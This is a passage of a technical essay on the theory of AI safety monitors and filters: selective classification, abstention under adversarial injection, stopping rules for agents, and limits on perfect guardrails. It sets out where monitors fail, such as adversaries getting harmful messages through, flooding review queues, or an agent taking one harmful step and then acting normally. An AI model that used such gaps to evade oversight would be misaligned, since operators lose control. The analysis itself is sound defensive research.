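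For a monitor, though, a 5% limit is weak protection. If 50 of the 1,000 messages are harmful, the filter could miss all of them and still meet the limit. The limit has to be well below the share of harmful messages to guarantee anything about misses.

A variant called URejectron comes closer to a pre-run forecast. It chooses the set $S$ without using labels or running the classifier, by looking for two rules that agree on the familiar inputs and disagree on many new ones. Nearly the same guarantee holds for any rule in the class that fits the labelled data. But URejectron may reject inputs unnecessarily. For example, if no familiar message scored between 10 and 15 but many new ones do, it could reject those new messages even though every threshold that fits the labels would pass them as safe.

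### The bounds

The strongest version of the guarantee allows an adversary who knows the labelled data, the filter and the algorithm. The adversary takes $n$ ordinary messages and replaces as many as they like with anything at all. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the accepted errors as a share of the altered batch, and the share of the original messages that the algorithm would reject, are both at most

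$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is both the number of labelled messages and the size of the batch, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the rules are. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, which is 1 for a threshold on one score and 1,001 for a linear probe on 1,000 activations. The table gives $\varepsilon^*$ for $\delta=5\%$.

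| | Threshold on one score | Linear probe on 1,000 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 labelled messages | 5.4% | No useful limit |
| 1,000,000 labelled messages | 0.65% | 20% |
| Labelled messages needed for 1% | About 390,000 | About 600 million |

A better algorithm can't improve this bound much in general, though results on real data may be better than the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of rules, the total of errors and rejections can't shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$. Cutting that total to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples, compared with about ten times as many when the new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones.

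### The assumptions in a deployed monitor

The argument for Rejectron assumes that the algorithm considers the correct rule among its candidates. People disagree about what is harmful, and no probe or classifier matches their judgements exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule is wrong on up to a share $\eta$ of inputs from each source, no method can guarantee to keep both errors and rejections below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta=1\%$, this bound is 3.5%.

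Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the sharpest known guarantee for this case, for certain kinds of training data. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs from each source, and no rule does better on the familiar ones. If the operator allows the algorithm to reject a share $r$ of familiar inputs, the guaranteed limit on accepted errors is about

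$$1\%+\frac{1\%+1\%}{r}.$$

With $r=10\%$, the limit is 21%, which is too loose for most monitors.

Labels also have to follow the same rule in both sources. This fails when an operator changes the policy, and it can fail when the text alone doesn't determine the correct label. For example, a nurse and a poisoner can send the same question about insulin. If most people who asked it last year were nurses and most who ask it now are not, a rule based only on the message can't be right about both groups. Rejectron also has no basis for rejecting the question if it is common in the labelled data.

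A live filter doesn't have a batch of future messages to examine either. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check afterwards, for example once a day. That would let an operator remove an offensive image but not undo an agent's payment. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that must answer or abstain on each input as it arrives, a problem introduced in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). An adversary can insert any number of inputs among the ordinary ones, and abstaining counts against the classifier only on ordinary inputs.

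If the classifier knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, the results are remarkably good. Over $T$ inputs it makes at most

$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes and abstains on an average of at most two ordinary inputs. For a threshold on one score and a million inputs, that is at most 48 mistakes. If the classifier doesn't know the distribution, mistakes and ordinary abstentions can both grow as $\sqrt{dT}$, or on the order of 1,000 each, even when the adversary has to choose every inserted input in advance.

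But these classifiers learn from correct labels as they go. The basic version receives a label after every input, and another version needs labels only for the inputs on which it gave a verdict. Human reviewers label only the messages on which the monitor abstained, so neither version would get the labels it needs.

Finally, the search for rival rules has to be feasible, and finding the rule with the fewest errors on arbitrary data can be intractable even for simple classes of rules. The seemingly easier task of accepting or rejecting a whole batch doesn't avoid this problem. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient way to do this for arbitrary training data would also yield an efficient PQ learner. Both tasks are therefore probably infeasible in the worst case even for linear rules,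 which many probes use. The difficulty disappears for linear rules if the learner can choose inputs and get their labels before it sees the new batch. For a probe, those inputs would be lists of activations, and there may be no message that produces them, which would leave a person with nothing to label.

Structured training data, such as data from a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), also makes the search easier. For such data, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first PQ learners whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features. The method finds a simple polynomial whose average square is much larger on the new batch than on familiar data, rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest, and repeats. Nearly all the rejected inputs come from outside the familiar source. The same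 technique improved methods that judge whole batches, which could previously reject a batch because of a tiny shift. The new versions tolerate a shift about as large as the error limit.

These algorithms are efficient mainly in theory. For linear rules that don't fit the data perfectly, the running time is the number of features raised to a power that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$, and $1/\varepsilon^4$ is 10,000 for an error limit of 10%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extend efficient PQ learning to richer classes of rules, but they also assume well-behaved training data, and a monitor's activations may not meet that assumption.

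### How much an adversary can force a monitor to abstain

Even when every assumption holds, an adversary can make the classifier abstain a great deal. Goldwasser and colleagues' limit on rejections in the new source is

$$\text{rej}_Q\le\text{rej}_P+\lVert P-Q\rVert,$$

where $\lVert P-Q\rVert$ is the total variation distance between the sources, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If 40% of traffic comes from an adversary and resembles nothing familiar, the classifier may reject all of that 40%, which could flood the review queue.

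The limit on $\text{rej}_P$ protects ordinary users from most of this, because their messages still resemble the labelled data. It doesn't protect honest newcomers, such as the first users who write in a new dialect, because the algorithm can't distinguish their messages from an attack. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning as a substitute for collecting more diverse training data.

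### A price for each abstention

In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replace the two separate limits with a single loss, as Chow did. Each error adds 1 to the loss and each abstention adds $c$. Their algorithm chooses abstentions to minimise the highest total loss possible under any rule that fits the labelled data.

In the earlier example with $c=0.2$, it would abstain on all 180 messages that score between 40 and 60. These abstentions count as 36 errors, and it can make no mistakes on the remaining messages. Rejectron's 150 rejections count as 30 errors, and it could make up to 30 actual errors as well, for a total of up to 60.

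If an adversary replaces a share $\gamma$ of the batch, the average cost per message is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$c\,\gamma+\frac{2d\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The first term is the loss an operator would incur if they knew exactly which messages the adversary had replaced and abstained on those. The second term is the usual added loss from learning from limited data, and it shrinks much faster with more data than Rejectron's bound does. With $\delta=5\%$, the second term is 0.33% for a threshold with 10,000 labelled messages and 4.2% for the linear probe with a million.

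An adversary who sends few messages can still get a large share of them through under this bound. If 100 of 10,000 messages come from an adversary and $c=0.2$, the limit for the threshold is 0.53%, equivalent to 53 errors. The guarantee therefore allows about half of the adversary's messages to get through.

### Stopping partway through a run

An agent acts in sequence, so one bad step can change everything after it. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to a system that copies an expert's actions and may stop at any step. The system learns from full recordings of the expert in a training environment. It also learns from the situations the expert encountered in a new environment, but without a record of what the expert did there.

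Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, chooses one policy to follow and a small set of validators, other policies that fit the recordings equally well. It acts as long as all the validators agree with the chosen policy, and stops at the first disagreement. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the run. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would give a worse guarantee, because the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the run's length.

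Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated environments, with an expert taking over whenever the system stopped. On a task with a heavier pendulum than in training, it closed 99.8% of the gap between the copying system and the expert, while stopping in 2.4% of runs in the training environment. On a walking robot with weakened motors, it closed 51%. In four of the five environments, a random set of validators did about as well, so the results support stopping at disagreement more than the particular way of choosing validators.

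A monitor that follows an agent's actions could use the same rule, handing the run to a person when equally well-supported monitors first disagree. This is an inference, since the experiments didn't involve monitors. Such a monitor would also share the method's weaknesses. Goel and colleagues limit how often the system stops in training, but after a large shift it may stop in nearly every run. When they gave the robot a single shove at the start, the method didn't help at all, because the later situations looked familiar. A monitor could likewise miss an agent that takes one harmful step and then acts normally.

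### Guards that inspect a program before it runs

All of these methods accept some errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines when a guard could make none. The guard reads a language model's output before anyone uses it, and must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. The paper proves that if the model can produce any finite text, such a guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a text is forbidden.

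A guard can always check whether an input contains a listed phrase, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is undecidable. A program that runs a long calculation and then deletes the files is harmful only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can determine that for every calculation (the halting problem). Any guard for this ban must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

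Under this result, a guard that makes infinitely many errors can still be wrong on only a tiny share of the inputs it receives in practice, and Amer and colleagues stress that they prove no minimum average error. A perfect guard also exists in principle if outputs have a maximum length, although the proof doesn't give a way to build it. If every program has a time limit that can be computed from its text, a guard can run each one in isolation and check what it does. A monitor can also enforce the ban perfectly, without predicting anything, if it sees every action as the program runs and can block the deletion.

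The theorem also doesn't rule out forecasting a monitor's verdicts. A deployed monitor reads a limited amount of text, does a limited amount of computation and stops, so anyone can find its verdict on an input by running it, using the same random numbers if it samples. But if "harmful" means that a program would ever delete files, no algorithm can tell for every verdict whether it is right, however simple the monitor is.

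### Whether a forecast can cost less than the run

A forecast of a monitor's verdict is useful only if it takes less compute or time than running the monitor. A forecaster that matched the monitor on every input with a fraction of the compute could replace it. Some computations probably have no such shortcut. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models, no input filter much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They built those models for the proof and acknowledge that they may be contrived. Forecasters probably face a similar limit, because a monitor might reach its verdict through a long calculation that a much faster forecaster could not complete.

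However, a forecaster that can abstain and let the monitor run doesn't need a shortcut for every input. Suppose it uses 1% as much compute as the monitor and abstains on 20% of ordinary messages. The total is then 21% of the compute needed to run the monitor on everything. An adversary who makes it abstain on every message raises this to 101%, so the forecaster adds only 1% to the worst case. But an operator with only enough capacity for the ordinary load would need nearly five times as much during the attack.

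Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in computer processors. A processor can wait to evaluate a condition, or it can predict which way the program will branch and start work early. A wrong prediction wastes some work, but the processor determines the correct branch either way. An operator could likewise act on the forecast while the monitor finishes in the background. The forecaster would then receive the monitor's verdict on every input, as the basic version of Blanchard and colleagues' method requires. This saves time but no computation, and an operator who skips the run to save money does not get the verdict.
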